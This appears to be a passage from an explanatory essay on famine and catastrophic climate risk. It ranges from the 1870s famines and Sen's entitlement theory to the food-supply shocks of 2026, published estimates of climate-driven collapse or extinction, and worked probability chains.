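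Davis blames the famine in India primarily on British policy rather than the weather. The viceroy, Lord Lytton, refused to interfere with the grain trade, and merchants exported a record 325,000 tonnes of wheat in 1877–78, enough to feed about 1.5 million people for a year. Officials made starving people do heavy labour in exchange for relief, and for a time cut the daily wage to about a pound of grain and a little money. In 1873–74, the government had responded to a drought in Bihar by importing about half a million tonnes of rice from Burma, and hardly anyone starved. Officials in London criticised the expense, and Sir Richard Temple, who had run that relief effort, enforced the harsher rules in 1877.

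Bihar is strong evidence that a different policy would have saved millions of Indians, though its drought was smaller and shorter. Policy explains less of the disaster in northern China. The Qing government was short of money after decades of rebellion, but it did send grain. Much of it piled up at the port of Tianjin because carts and pack animals could not carry enough over the mountains to Shanxi, the worst-hit province. A railway might have helped more there than a change in policy.

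Governments learned from these disasters. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* says the disasters led to much more effective famine codes in India, which told officials when to open relief works. It also traces the modern famine warning system to African famines after the El Niños of 1972 and 1983, and says this system is now breaking down.

### Can people starve when there is enough food?

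In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argues that people can starve even when their country has plenty of food. The book opens by calling starvation "the characteristic of some people not having enough food to eat". Sen uses the term "entitlement" for the food a person can obtain by growing it, buying it, working for it or receiving it from the state. Famine occurs when the entitlements of a large group collapse, and a failed harvest is only one possible cause.

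Sen's main example is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed 2 to 3 million people. By Sen's figures, the food supply that year was about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, but 13 per cent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending and hoarding drove up the price of rice, and the wages of farm labourers didn't keep up. Labourers, fishermen and craftsmen starved, while peasants who grew their own rice fared better.

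Some historians think Sen relied on poor statistics. Mark Tauger argues that a fungal disease destroyed far more of Bengal's rice than the official figures show. If he is right, Bengal is a weaker example of famine without a food shortage, but the pattern of who died still fits Sen's account. A shortage also causes hunger through entitlements, because it raises prices until some people can't afford food.

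Sen's argument implies that a world that lost 10 per cent of its crops would not necessarily have a famine, since it would still have enough food for everyone. A terrible famine could still occur, because markets distribute food according to who has money. But the argument does not rule out famine from a true global shortage. If the world lost so much food that even equal rations were too small, good policy would reduce the number of deaths without preventing them all.

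### Where is the spare food?

Before that point, many crops now used for other purposes could be redirected to feed people. Of every 100 units of crop calories, livestock eat 40, and biofuel and other non-food uses take 15, according to Project Drawdown. The table shows how losing 10 units would affect the human food supply.

| Who uses less | Crops eaten directly | Animal products | Total food | Change |
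|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 45 | 5 | 50 | |
| Biofuel and other non-food users | 45 | 5 | 50 | 0% |
| Livestock farmers | 45 | 3.75 | 48.75 | −2.5% |
| Everyone equally | 40.5 | 4.5 | 45 | −10% |
| Only people who eat crops directly | 35 | 5 | 40 | −20% |

The UN Environment Programme estimates that shops, restaurants and households throw away 19 per cent of the food that reaches them. Halving that waste would save nearly another 5 units, but this is the least useful kind of slack, because a government can order an ethanol plant to stop buying maize far more easily than it can retrieve leftovers from millions of kitchens. The people who waste the most food also seldom live near people who are starving.

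Hungry people need little grain compared with what livestock eat. An emergency ration of 2,100 kilocalories a day is about 210 kilograms of grain a year. Feeding 100 million people entirely on grain would take 21 million tonnes, or 2 per cent of the cereals livestock now eat. At $250 a tonne, the grain would cost about $5 billion, plus transport.

Markets alone don't move the grain there. In 2012 drought cut the American maize harvest by 13 per cent. According to the US Department of Agriculture, use for feed then fell by about 5 per cent and use for ethanol by about 7 per cent, while exports fell by half. Many of the foreign buyers were also feeding animals, so this was not a famine, but it shows that foreign buyers give way before American meat and fuel producers do.

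For crops now used as biofuel and animal feed to reach hungry people, governments would have to suspend biofuel mandates, which force fuel companies to buy crops at almost any price. Livestock farmers would have to slaughter animals early, probably in return for compensation. Exporting countries would have to keep allowing grain exports, and somebody would have to pay for grain that poor families can't afford and get it past any war or blockade. People can eat maize, wheat and barley meant for animals if the grain is free of mould toxins, but they can't eat silage.

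When a blockade cut off Denmark's feed imports in 1917, the government had farmers kill most of their pigs and fed people the grain and potatoes the pigs would have eaten. The death rate fell. Germany had killed millions of pigs in 1915, also to save food for people, but it did so in a hurry and much of the meat spoiled. Hundreds of thousands of German civilians still died of hunger and related diseases by the end of the war.

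The buffer in the food supply has been shrinking in 2026. The World Bank's *Food prices climb as conflicts and El Niño tighten grain supplies* reports that high energy prices have raised demand for soybean and palm oil as fuel. The United States has set record biofuel requirements, and Indonesia is raising the share of palm oil in its biodiesel from 40 to 50 per cent. These policies make sense to a government short of diesel, but they take more vegetable oil out of the food supply when it is already tight.

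### Could the world make food without ordinary harvests?

ALLFED researches "resilient foods", which people could produce even if normal farming failed. Examples include seaweed, sugar made from wood fibre in converted paper mills, protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, and hardy crops moved to warmer regions. Most of the research concerns a nuclear war or huge volcanic eruption that blocks sunlight for years, which would be a much worse shock to farming than any that climate models project for this century.

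In *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (2024), Jehn and colleagues estimated that seaweed farms could expand within 9 to 14 months to supply the equivalent of 45 per cent of the world's food demand. Most of the seaweed would have to be used for animal feed and fuel, because it contains too much iodine for people to eat in bulk. Rivers and colleagues (2024), also from ALLFED, modelled the whole food system in a nuclear winter and found that rationing, diverting animal feed to people and adding resilient foods could in principle prevent global famine, as long as countries kept trading.

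That condition is the plan's weak point, because a catastrophe would threaten the open trade, working factories and fast international cooperation it needs. Nobody has expanded seaweed farming or converted paper mills nearly this fast, and most of the estimates come from people who work with ALLFED. Resilient foods also address a shortage of production, but on Sen's account most famines happen because people lack access to food. Bacterial protein, for example, costs several times as much as soybean protein, so families who can't afford maize could not buy it without help.

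The objection that a backup plan would make governments less careful about preventing disasters seems weak, since few leaders would risk a famine because they had a plan to grow seaweed. ALLFED mostly argues for research, pilot plants and written plans, which are cheap enough to justify even if the chance of needing them is small. But for a loss of 5 or 10 per cent, which bad weather could plausibly cause, diverting crops from animal feed and biofuel would be quicker and far cheaper.

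### The shocks of 2026

The food supply faces three threats at once in 2026, one of which is El Niño. The UN weather agency's *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (WMO, 2026) ranks it as the strongest since modern records began in 1950 and forecasts a peak in December or January. The American agency NOAA ranks it below the record, according to Inquisitr's *El Niño is strongest on record, WMO says* (2026). The disagreement matters little to farmers, because the event is very strong by either measure. *UN Issues Stark 2027 Warning Over Record El Niño* (Dixon, 2026) reports that the surface of the central and eastern equatorial Pacific should average 3.6 °C above normal from December to February.

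A strong El Niño doesn't always raise food prices. Early in the 2015 El Niño, WFP, the UN's food aid agency, found that the typical price of maize across 22 countries had risen only 2.1 per cent between the first and second quarters. Scientists have compared the 2026 El Niño to the one of 1877–78, but experts quoted in Gizmodo's *Could This Super El Niño Trigger a Global Food Crisis* say it could not cause a severe food shortage without political and economic failures.

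The war over Iran has disrupted the supply of fertiliser. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran has since restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Before the war, about a third of the world's traded urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser, passed through the strait, according to *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis* (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026). So did nearly half of the sulphur shipped by sea, which factories need to make phosphate fertiliser. The strait normally carries a smaller share of all fertiliser shipments, 16 per cent by the estimate in *Fertilizer Shipments Should Bounce Back with U.S.-Iran Deal* (MarineLink, 2026).

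The closure of the Strait of Hormuz has been partial. Maritime Logistics Professional's *Fertilizer Exports Ramp Up Through Strait of Hormuz* (2026) described a recovery in June after an interim peace deal. The recovery didn't last. Rahman (2026), in *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies*, reports that fertiliser exports from the Middle East were down 70 per cent by the end of October. Other suppliers filled part of the gap, and China allowed more exports. IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026) found in September that nitrogen prices were returning to pre-war levels, while phosphate remained scarce and expensive because of a sulphur shortage.

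Jorge Moreira da Silva, who leads the UN's effort to get fertiliser through the strait, gave a darker account in November. In AFP's *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz* (2026), he says fertiliser prices have risen by 30 per cent, farmers in Nepal can no longer afford any, and 45 million people could face acute food insecurity if countries keep missing planting seasons. He says five fertiliser ships a day would be enough to avoid this, and that the UN could start the scheme within ten days of an agreement. He gave the 45 million figure as a warning while pressing both sides for a deal.

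The third threat is to grain ships and ports in the Black Sea, which Russia and Ukraine have both been attacking since early summer (Epureanu and Mereminskaya, *Reaping what they sow*, 2026). On 12 August a Ukrainian strike halted two large grain terminals at Novorossiysk. Within days more than 90 per cent of Russia's grain export capacity in the region was out of action, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Strikes Halt Most Russian Grain Export Capacity in Black Sea Region* (2026). Good (2026) reports in *Black Sea Shipping Attacks Hammer Russian and Ukrainian Grain Exports* that Russia's grain exports through the Black Sea and Sea of Azov were 0.3 million tonnes in September, compared with 4.74 million a year earlier, and that Ukraine's port exports fell from 2.1 to 0.81 million tonnes. Russia let grain ships leave the Sea of Azov again in late October, Good adds.

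Together the two countries' ports lost about 5.7 million tonnes in a month, more than a tenth of the world's usual cereal trade. Some of that grain left by other routes, but the disruption affected the largest wheat exporter and one of its main rivals in the busiest part of the season. The danger has not passed. *Ukraine Says Russia Hit Two Grain Ships Near Odesa* (Good, 2026) reports that Russia hit two ships carrying more than 100,000 tonnes of grain near the port in late November.

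Yet wheat prices in Chicago rose only about 3 per cent on the day of the Novorossiysk attack, according to MarineLink's *Ukraine Attacks Naval Base, Grain Terminals at Novorossiysk* (2026). In November the FAO food price index was 5.4 per cent higher than a year earlier but, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Food Prices Extend Monthly Fall in November* (2026), still 17.6 per cent below its March 2022 peak. The World Bank's separate index, which gives less weight to meat and dairy than the FAO's, rose 15 per cent in the year to October.

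Prices didn't rise further mainly because there was plenty of grain. The 2026 harvest was close to the previous year's record, and total grain supply was the second highest ever. American wheat output fell 23 per cent, but maize was so abundant in the United States that its price fell in November. Maize stocks equal 21.5 per cent of a year's use, compared with 13.2 per cent in 2010–11. Egypt, Morocco and Turkey, which usually buy a lot of wheat, had good harvests and needed less from the Black Sea. Thukral and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Analysis-Decades of farm gains, inventories strengthen food system against 'super' El Nino*, add that the world now has more large exporters than in past El Niños, though Russia is one of their two examples.

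Governments have also so far avoided a repeat of the export restrictions of 2008. In November the World Bank still listed such restrictions as a risk, along with a stronger El Niño and a longer war in the Black Sea. Rice needs the closest watching because its harvest is falling for the first time in a decade, and FAO's rice price index rose 4.8 per cent in November as some Asian countries returned to the market.

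Time lags also explain some of the stability in food prices. A fertiliser shortage in one season reduces the harvest in the next. *Why Have Global Food Prices Remained Relatively Stable* (Macall, 2026) summarises research by Algieri, Kornher and von Braun, who warn that the costs of energy, fertiliser and shipping have not yet fully reached food prices. FAO reports that high fertiliser and fuel prices are already discouraging farmers from planting more wheat for 2027, and that South African farmers may plant about 10 per cent less maize. In the World Bank's bad scenario, with long conflicts and a more damaging El Niño, food prices in 2027 rise above their 2022 level.

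The year 2026 has been a good test of how the food trade copes with blocked ports, and it has coped better than many people feared. It has not yet had to cope with a large harvest failure, because production has hardly fallen. Many people are also going hungry despite the calm in world markets. Food prices in Sudan doubled in six months, by Moreira da Silva's account, and food inflation in Iran reached 122 per cent. *The Grain Is There. The World's Hungry Can't Reach It* (Roberts, 2026) quotes a resident of a camp in North Darfur who said that no more than 15 per cent of the planting there had succeeded, but even a complete failure of that harvest would barely change a world price index.

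### From hunger to collapse

Hunger could do wider damage by bringing down governments or starting wars, which would ruin more harvests. In *Re-framing the threat of global warming*, Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2021) examined how much evidence supports these links. They searched for empirical studies linking climate change, food insecurity and signs of social collapse such as conflict, migration and starvation. They drew the links as a causal loop diagram, a network of arrows from causes to effects. Each arrow's thickness shows how many studies support it, and its colour shows what type of method those studies used.

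Some of the steps from lost harvests to social collapse have good support. In *Rising Food Prices, Food Price Volatility, and Social Unrest*, Bellemare (2015) compared monthly world food prices with news reports of unrest from 1990 to 2011. He used natural disasters to test whether prices caused the unrest, and found that higher prices led to more of it. In April 2008, Haiti's senate dismissed the prime minister after a week of food riots. The 1973 famine in Ethiopia helped end Haile Selassie's rule.

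The link from climate to war is weaker. For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach and colleagues (2019) asked experts with opposing views how much climate had contributed to the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. Their estimates ranged from 3 to 20 per cent, and all the experts thought that poverty, weak states and earlier violence mattered more. Selby and colleagues (2017) re-examined Syria, the usual example of a climate war, and found no solid evidence that people displaced by the severe drought before the 2011 uprising had helped to start the war.

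A diagram of this kind can show that a loop exists without showing how strong it is. Suppose each 1 per cent fall in food supply caused enough conflict to remove another 0.2 per cent. Each round of losses would be smaller than the last, as with most climate feedbacks, and the total loss would be 1.25 per cent. For collapse, each round would have to be at least as large as the one before. Richards and colleagues don't estimate these strengths, and the studies they collected mostly concern single links in single countries. Those studies support at least the links drawn as thick arrows, but the full loop is still a hypothesis at the global scale.

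History suggests that states are tougher than the diagram might imply. The famine of the 1870s killed about 10 million people or more in northern China, but the Qing dynasty lasted another three decades. British rule in India also survived famine that decade. But when famine is confined to one region, a government can still tax other regions and draw food from them. No modern state has faced a severe food shortage at the same time as all its trading partners.

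Laybourn, Evans and Dyke (2023) describe another, slower route in *Derailment risk*. As climate damage grows, governments may devote so much money and attention to emergencies that they stop cutting emissions, which leads to more damage later. The model is conceptual, and they have no data to measure how likely this is. It also allows the opposite result, in which people respond to disasters by acting faster. Europe responded in both ways when Russia cut its gas supply in 2022. Several governments brought back coal plants, and the European Union installed a record amount of solar power that year.

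## How likely are these scenarios?

Future warming depends largely on how much more coal, oil and gas people burn. In 2022, Kemp and colleagues called climate catastrophe "a dangerously underexplored topic" in *Climate Endgame*, a paper in the American science journal *PNAS*. Three critics replied in the journal that scientists already give extreme scenarios too much attention. The debate began with emissions and ended with two estimates of the same risk that differed by a factor of 500 million.

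### Do scientists neglect the worst cases?

*Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023) says that fewer than a tenth of the temperature mentions in IPCC reports are of 3 °C or more, which is part of the evidence that these scenarios are neglected. *Climate Endgame* also cites a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 189 had a dedicated discussion of extreme health effects or of wider risks such as famine and conflict. None of the IPCC's fourteen special reports had dealt with catastrophic climate change.

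Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, found that the emissions scenario SSP5-8.5 and its older equivalent, RCP8.5, made up roughly half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's last two reports on climate impacts. Pielke (2022), in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, adds that about 20 studies a day used one of the two in 2022.

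Both counts can be right, because a study can assume extreme emissions without examining a catastrophe. Jägermeyr and colleagues used SSP5-8.5 for their crop projections, but they estimated average yields, with no AMOC collapse, export bans or famine. In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) similarly call scenario counts a poor measure of research on extreme risk. But the critics are right that much of what people read about the future of crops is an average result for an emissions path the world will probably not follow.

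Burgess and colleagues also worry that fear can lead to harmful policies. Wrong predictions about overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. In 2021 Sri Lanka's government, worried about pollution, suddenly banned synthetic fertiliser, which helped cause a farming crisis. Kemp and colleagues answer that research on nuclear winter encouraged disarmament, but Pielke quotes a historian who found that the Reagan administration used the idea to justify building more weapons. These effects don't change the probability of a catastrophe, but the overpopulation scare does show that confident predictions of famine have failed before.

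### How high could emissions go?

Burgess and colleagues consider both SSP5-8.5 and SSP3-7.0 implausible. SSP3-7.0 assumes heavy reliance on coal in 2100 and no climate policy. They regard SSP2-4.5 as a more plausible high end, with a very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100. Researchers project that warming in that range would cause economic damage of about 2 to 15 per cent of world output. Even under pessimistic assumptions about growth, output per person more than doubles in most countries by 2100.

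Kemp and colleagues agree that emissions as high as SSP3-7.0 or SSP5-8.5 appear unlikely. But they argue that the planet could still reach the temperatures associated with those paths if the climate responds more strongly than expected or people keep emitting for longer. The range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C allows for a fairly sensitive climate, but it leaves out most tipping points, which would probably add a few tenths of a degree by 2100, and does not cover the following century.

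Van Vuuren and colleagues, who planned the scenarios for the next generation of climate models, have since agreed with the critics on emissions. They judge emissions as high as SSP5-8.5 to be implausible because renewable energy has become cheap, governments have adopted climate policies, and emissions have grown more slowly than that path assumed. The new set still includes a high scenario for studying severe effects, but its emissions are lower than those in SSP5-8.5. The new scenarios also continue beyond 2100, which addresses one of Kemp and colleagues' complaints.

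Recent projections of warming by 2100 under current policies range from 2.6 to 2.9 °C. The UN Environment Programme projects 2.8 °C, Hausfather projects 2.9 °C, and Climate Action Tracker, a research group, estimated 2.6 °C in late 2025. The International Energy Agency estimated about 2.9 °C for policies already in force and 2.5 °C if governments also carry out the ones they have proposed. Projections are no longer falling quickly, as Climate Action Tracker's estimate has dropped only 0.1 °C since 2021.

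Pielke objects that the upper figure of 3.9 °C in *Climate Endgame* came from a study with emissions data only up to 2015, and that newer data gave 2.9 °C. But the 3.9 °C allows for a climate that is more sensitive than expected, while the 2.9 °C is the top of a range of central estimates. The 3.5 °C in his letter is a fairer comparison, and using it reduces the gap from 1 °C to 0.4 °C.

The chance of much greater warming depends heavily on the period considered. *Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead 2023) puts the most likely warming on current policies at about 2.7 °C, the chance of 4 °C at around 5 per cent, and the chance of 6 °C well below 1 per cent. Hausfather's estimate of the chance of passing 4 °C is far higher, at about 30 per cent, partly because it covers the years up to 2150. Warming continues for as long as people emit carbon dioxide, so a world that reaches 2.9 °C in 2100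 with emissions still high would reach 4 °C within a few more decades.

Surveys of IPCC authors give similar central figures. In a 2021 survey by the journal *Nature*, about 60 per cent of the 92 authors who replied expected at least 3 °C of warming by 2100. In a 2024 survey by *The Guardian*, 77 per cent of the 380 who replied expected at least 2.5 °C, and a little over 40 per cent expected at least 3 °C. Wynes and colleagues surveyed 211 authors for a paper published the same year and found a median estimate of 2.7 °C. These surveys add little to the projections, because most IPCC authors have no special knowledge of future energy policy and those who reply may be more worried than those who don't.

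Kemp still warns against ruling out very high emissions. He cites a study of long-run economic growth that found a greater than 35 per cent chance of exceeding RCP8.5. (*Climate Endgame* misreports this as RCP8.5 becoming 35 per cent more likely.) But rapid growth produces such emissions only if most of the extra energy comes from fossil fuels, which has become less likely as the price of solar and wind power has fallen. His more general warning is harder to dismiss, because even the best forecasters do badly on political events more than a year ahead, and emissions in 2080 depend on decades of politics.

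### One in twenty or one in ten billion?

In their reply, Kemp and colleagues divide climate risk into five layers: emissions, the response of the Earth system, the impacts, the fragility of society, and how people react. They then suppose that each layer has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophic outcome. If the layers are independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

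or about one in twenty. Pielke calls this a "simple math mistake". He multiplies the five 1 per cent risks together, which gives one in ten billion.

Both sums are correct. Kemp and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one layer fails, while Pielke calculates the chance that all of them do. The table shows how the result changes with the number of layers that must fail to cause a catastrophe.

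| Layers that must fail | Chance |
|---|---|
| At least one | 1 in 20 |
| At least two | 1 in 1,000 |
| At least three | 1 in 100,000 |
| All five | 1 in 10 billion |

A single failure would rarely cause a catastrophe. Very high emissions would kill few people if the climate turned out to be insensitive, and a fragile society may get through the century if its harvests hold up. But a catastrophe wouldn't require an extreme outcome in every layer. Moderate emissions, a severe drought and a round of export bans could do great harm even with average climate sensitivity. If the layers are independent and 1 per cent is the right figure for each, the true probability is probably somewhere in the middle rows.

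Neither assumption is reliable. Kemp and colleagues say that the layers are not independent, and they chose 1 per cent only as an illustration. If each layer had a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least two failures would be about 1 in 44. The one-in-twenty figure is therefore not an estimate of the risk, though readers could easily mistake it for one.

### What do the published probabilities measure?

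Estimates of "catastrophic climate risk" can refer to a shift in an ocean current, a food shortage or the end of humanity. Wescombe and colleagues report that forecasts put the probability of an AMOC collapse this century at over 10 per cent. They report the same figure for a nuclear war and for an eruption large enough to change the climate. If each had a probability of exactly 10 per cent and they were independent, the probability of at least one happening would be 27 per cent. None of the three would be certain to cause a global catastrophic food failure, and the 10 per cent figure for the AMOC is a judgement on a question about which oceanographers disagree widely.

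The record of past harvests only loosely limits estimates of how likely a large food shock is. Jehn and colleagues found no global catastrophic food failure between 1961 and 2023, but even if the yearly chance were nearly 5 per cent, or about once in 22 years, there would be a one in twenty chance of seeing none in those 63 years. In 2015, a taskforce of British and American experts estimated that what had been a once-in-a-century production shock could happen once every thirty years or more often by 2040. At a rate of once every thirty years, the chance of at least one between 2040 and 2100 would be 87 per cent. But the taskforce meant a single very bad year, which stocks could largely cover, not a lasting shortage.

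In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimate of the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, about 1 in 1,000. He defines an existential catastrophe as either extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, for example through a collapse from which humanity never recovers. His estimate for all causes was about 1 in 6, with most of the risk coming from artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics.

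Ord has since become less worried about climate change. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he explains that emissions are heading for the lower half of the range scientists once considered, and that the IPCC has narrowed its range for climate sensitivity. The estimated chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C was about 1 in 6 when he wrote the book and is now roughly half that. He gives no new number for the existential risk.

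| Event | Published estimate | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| AMOC collapse this century | Over 10% | Wescombe and colleagues |
| AMOC collapse at 4 °C of warming | 1–5% in models, which probably understate it | Halstead |
| Once-in-a-century harvest shock | 1 in 30 a year or more by 2040 | British and American taskforce |
| Existential catastrophe from climate change within 100 years | About 1 in 1,000, since revised downwards | Ord |
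| Existential catastrophe from its indirect effects | About 1 in 100,000, and hard to raise above 1 in 1,000 | Halstead |
| Extinction from its direct effects, over all time | Hard to raise above 1 in 100,000 | Halstead |

None of the estimates in the table gives the chance that climate change kills 10 or 25 per cent of humanity, the thresholds for decimation and global catastrophe in *Climate Endgame*. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, a 2023 paper, calls societal collapse from climate change a "non-negligible risk" but explicitly declines to assign a probability. In a much-cited 2008 survey, risk experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes at 19 per cent, but the survey had no question about climate change.

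In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) explain why such numbers are weak. Some catastrophes are so rare that there is hardly any evidence about their frequency. Others have no precedent, so experts have to rely on judgement, and still others involve several interacting trends. They think it reasonable to regard Ord's figures as partly guesswork, and they note that the philosopher David Thorstad finds Ord's climate figure too high. Ord says he is aiming for the right order of magnitude, but even that is uncertain for climate change, since his figure and Halstead's best guess differ by a factor of 100.

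### The case against extinction

Halstead argues that people could not heat the planet enough to kill everyone, even if they tried. Estimates of recoverable fossil fuel range from 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon. Burning all of it would most likely warm the planet by 7 °C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5 °C. It would also require great advances in coal mining while progress in clean energy almost stopped.

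The most direct route to extinction would be a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming feeds on itself until the oceans evaporate. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that he had assumed he could rule this out immediately, but found that he couldn't. Halstead cites models in which a runaway requires at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide. If people burned 3 trillion tonnes of carbon and the land and sea absorbed none of it, the concentration would reach only about 1,800 parts per million. The planet has also been more than 17 °C hotter several times in the past without a runaway.

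Short of that, some places would stay habitable. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warns that crop failures, rising seas and extreme heat would make whole regions uninhabitable and displace huge numbers of people. But even at 9.5 °C of warming, the far north and south would be cool enough for people to live and grow food, although billions of others might die or have to move.

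Halstead also considers indirect effects, mainly war between great powers. Failed harvests could cause civil conflict, and countries in civil conflict are somewhat more likely to have disputes with other countries. He finds it plausible that this could worsen relations between India and Pakistan or India and China, but much harder to see how it could be an important cause of a war between the United States and either Russia or China. His best guess for the indirect risk is 1 in 100,000. This comes from a model he built on a subject with almost no research, and he warns that such models can give a false impression of precision.

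The argument about direct effects is convincing. Heat, drought and bad harvests would have to kill people in Iceland, Patagonia and Tasmania as well as in Pakistan, and no climate projection comes close to that. The figure for indirect effects is much less certain, because it depends on how wars start and what happens after them.

### The case for taking extinction seriously

Kemp thinks no single hazard is likely to cause human extinction, so he would rather ask how several disasters could interact than whether climate change alone could kill everyone. He argues that Ord and MacAskill ask whether warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, or farming impossible, and treat the answer as if it settled whether humans could go extinct. Several stresses combined in each of the five great mass extinctions, and warming probably played a central part in all of them. Kemp cites a 2021 study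 in which 5.2 °C of warming would be enough to cause another mass extinction.

His example begins in 2075, with the planet 4 °C warmer. After a hurricane hits New York, NATO starts spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This raises international tensions, a nuclear war breaks out, and the spraying stops. The particles fall out of the air within a few years, so once the nuclear winter has passed, the planet warms by 4.5 °C within decades. The few billion survivors face damaged fisheries, few easily accessible fossil fuels, and an engineered smallpox virus that escaped from a laboratory. They fail to rebuild the industry needed to cool the planet again, and the last of them dies in New Zealand.

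Kemp offers this scenario as speculation, and each added event makes it less probable. It is useful for showing what climate change could contribute. Warming gives governments a reason to start the spraying, which adds to the tensions before the war. It also worsens the conditions the survivors face. *Climate Endgame* calls this latent risk, meaning damage that people could manage in normal times but that becomes dangerous after another disaster.

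The weakest part of the story is the extinction of the survivors. Many of them give up industry on purpose, but people lived without it for some 300,000 years, through ice ages and rapid changes in climate. A mass extinction of other species would make life much harder, but humans eat almost anything and can move, store food and breed crops. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that human extinction "remains a very high bar", even for several threats combined. Kemp's argument is more persuasive for a collapse lasting centuries than for human extinction.

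### Where do they disagree?

Halstead and Kemp both think climate change is very unlikely to cause human extinction directly, and both accept that severe warming would make it harder to recover from a nuclear war or a pandemic. They disagree about how much climate change adds to the chance of those disasters, and about how often survivors would fail to recover.

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Kemp has worked, therefore prefer to ask how much climate change contributes to the total risk. In principle, the answer is the difference between the risk with climate change and the risk without it. To use invented numbers, suppose that without climate change the chance of nuclear war this century is 10 per cent, and the chance that such a war leads to extinction is 1 in 1,000. The risk of extinction from nuclear war this century would then be 1 in 10,000.

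Suppose a war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to extinction. If climate change only raises the chance of war from 10 to 11 per cent, it adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk of extinction, which happens to equal Halstead's best guess. If it also makes recovery harder, so that the chance of extinction after a war rises to 1 in 200, it adds about 1 in 2,200, or 45 times as much. With these numbers, nearly all the added risk comes from the effect on recovery, about which there is very little evidence.

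This way of thinking is sounder than asking whether climate change is itself an existential risk, because it includes indirect effects through war or disease. But almost anything can count as a contributor. Inequality, misinformation and bad government also make a nuclear war more likely or more harmful, and a researcher who traces the links without estimating their size can't say which matters most.

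### Working through one chain

The same arithmetic applies to food. One route to mass death would start with an AMOC collapse, followed by a fall of more than 10 per cent in world crop yields, a breakdown of the trade that feeds importing countries, and the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The chance of the whole sequence is the product of the chances of its steps. The numbers below are illustrations, chosen to be easy to follow and to argue with. In the first column, the chance of each step does not depend on the steps before it, while in the second, each failure makes the next more likely.

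| Step | Independent steps | Linked steps |
|---|---|---|
| The AMOC collapses | 10% | 10% |
| World yields fall by more than 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Trade fails to supply importers | 10% | 40% |
| At least 10% of humanity dies | 5% | 20% |
| All four | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 310 |

Linking the steps makes the outcome 32 times as likely, although the chance of an AMOC collapse stays the same. There are good reasons to expect links. The only estimate of the world yield loss after an AMOC collapse is about 11 per cent, so a loss above 10 per cent would be far more likely than usual. A shortage of that size would give exporting governments a strong reason to keep grain at home, as they did with rice in 2008. If trade then broke down, countries that depend on imports would have few other ways to feed people.

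The links can also lower the risk. An AMOC collapse would probably take decades, and its early effects would be easy to notice. Governments might use the time to build up stocks, agree to keep trade open and plan how to use animal feed as human food. If that kept the chance of a trade failure at 20 per cent and of mass death at 5 per cent, the overall chance would be 1 in 2,500, even with the higher chance of a yield loss.

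The estimate multiplies the probabilities of the steps, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The step with the least certain probability therefore matters most. The next table starts from the linked version and changes one step at a time, from a low value that an informed optimist might choose to a high value that an informed pessimist might choose.

| Step | Low and high values | Chance of all four |
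|---|---|---|
| AMOC collapse | 2% and 50% | 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 63 |
| Yield loss | 10% and 70% | 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 180 |
| Trade failure | 10% and 80% | 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 160 |
| Mass death | 1% and 50% | 1 in 6,300 to 1 in 125 |

The last step has the widest range, and a good argument supports the low end. The world would still grow enough food for everyone after an 11 per cent loss, so a tenth of humanity would have to die while livestock and fuel companies kept using more than enough grain to save them. Even the famines of the 1870s killed less than 4 per cent of the world's population. If the last step has a 1 per cent chance, the probability of the whole chain is 1 in 6,300. A much larger loss of food would justify a much higher figure, but an AMOC collapse seems unlikely to cause such a loss without severe warming as well.

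The range for the AMOC is the next widest, and research could narrow it. Most of the work on catastrophic food risk concerns the first two steps, where scientists have models and measurements. The last two depend on decisions that governments haven't yet made, so better climate models would do little to settle how likely they are.

This chain of events is only one way mass death could happen. Other chains could start with a very sensitive climate, several breadbasket failures in a row, or a war that coincides with a bad harvest. The probabilities of the steps within a chain multiply, but the probabilities of separate chains roughly add up when they are small. Five other chains, each as likely as the linked version of this one, would bring the total to about 1 in 50. If they were each as likely as the version with a 1 per cent chance of mass death, the total would be about 1 in 1,000.
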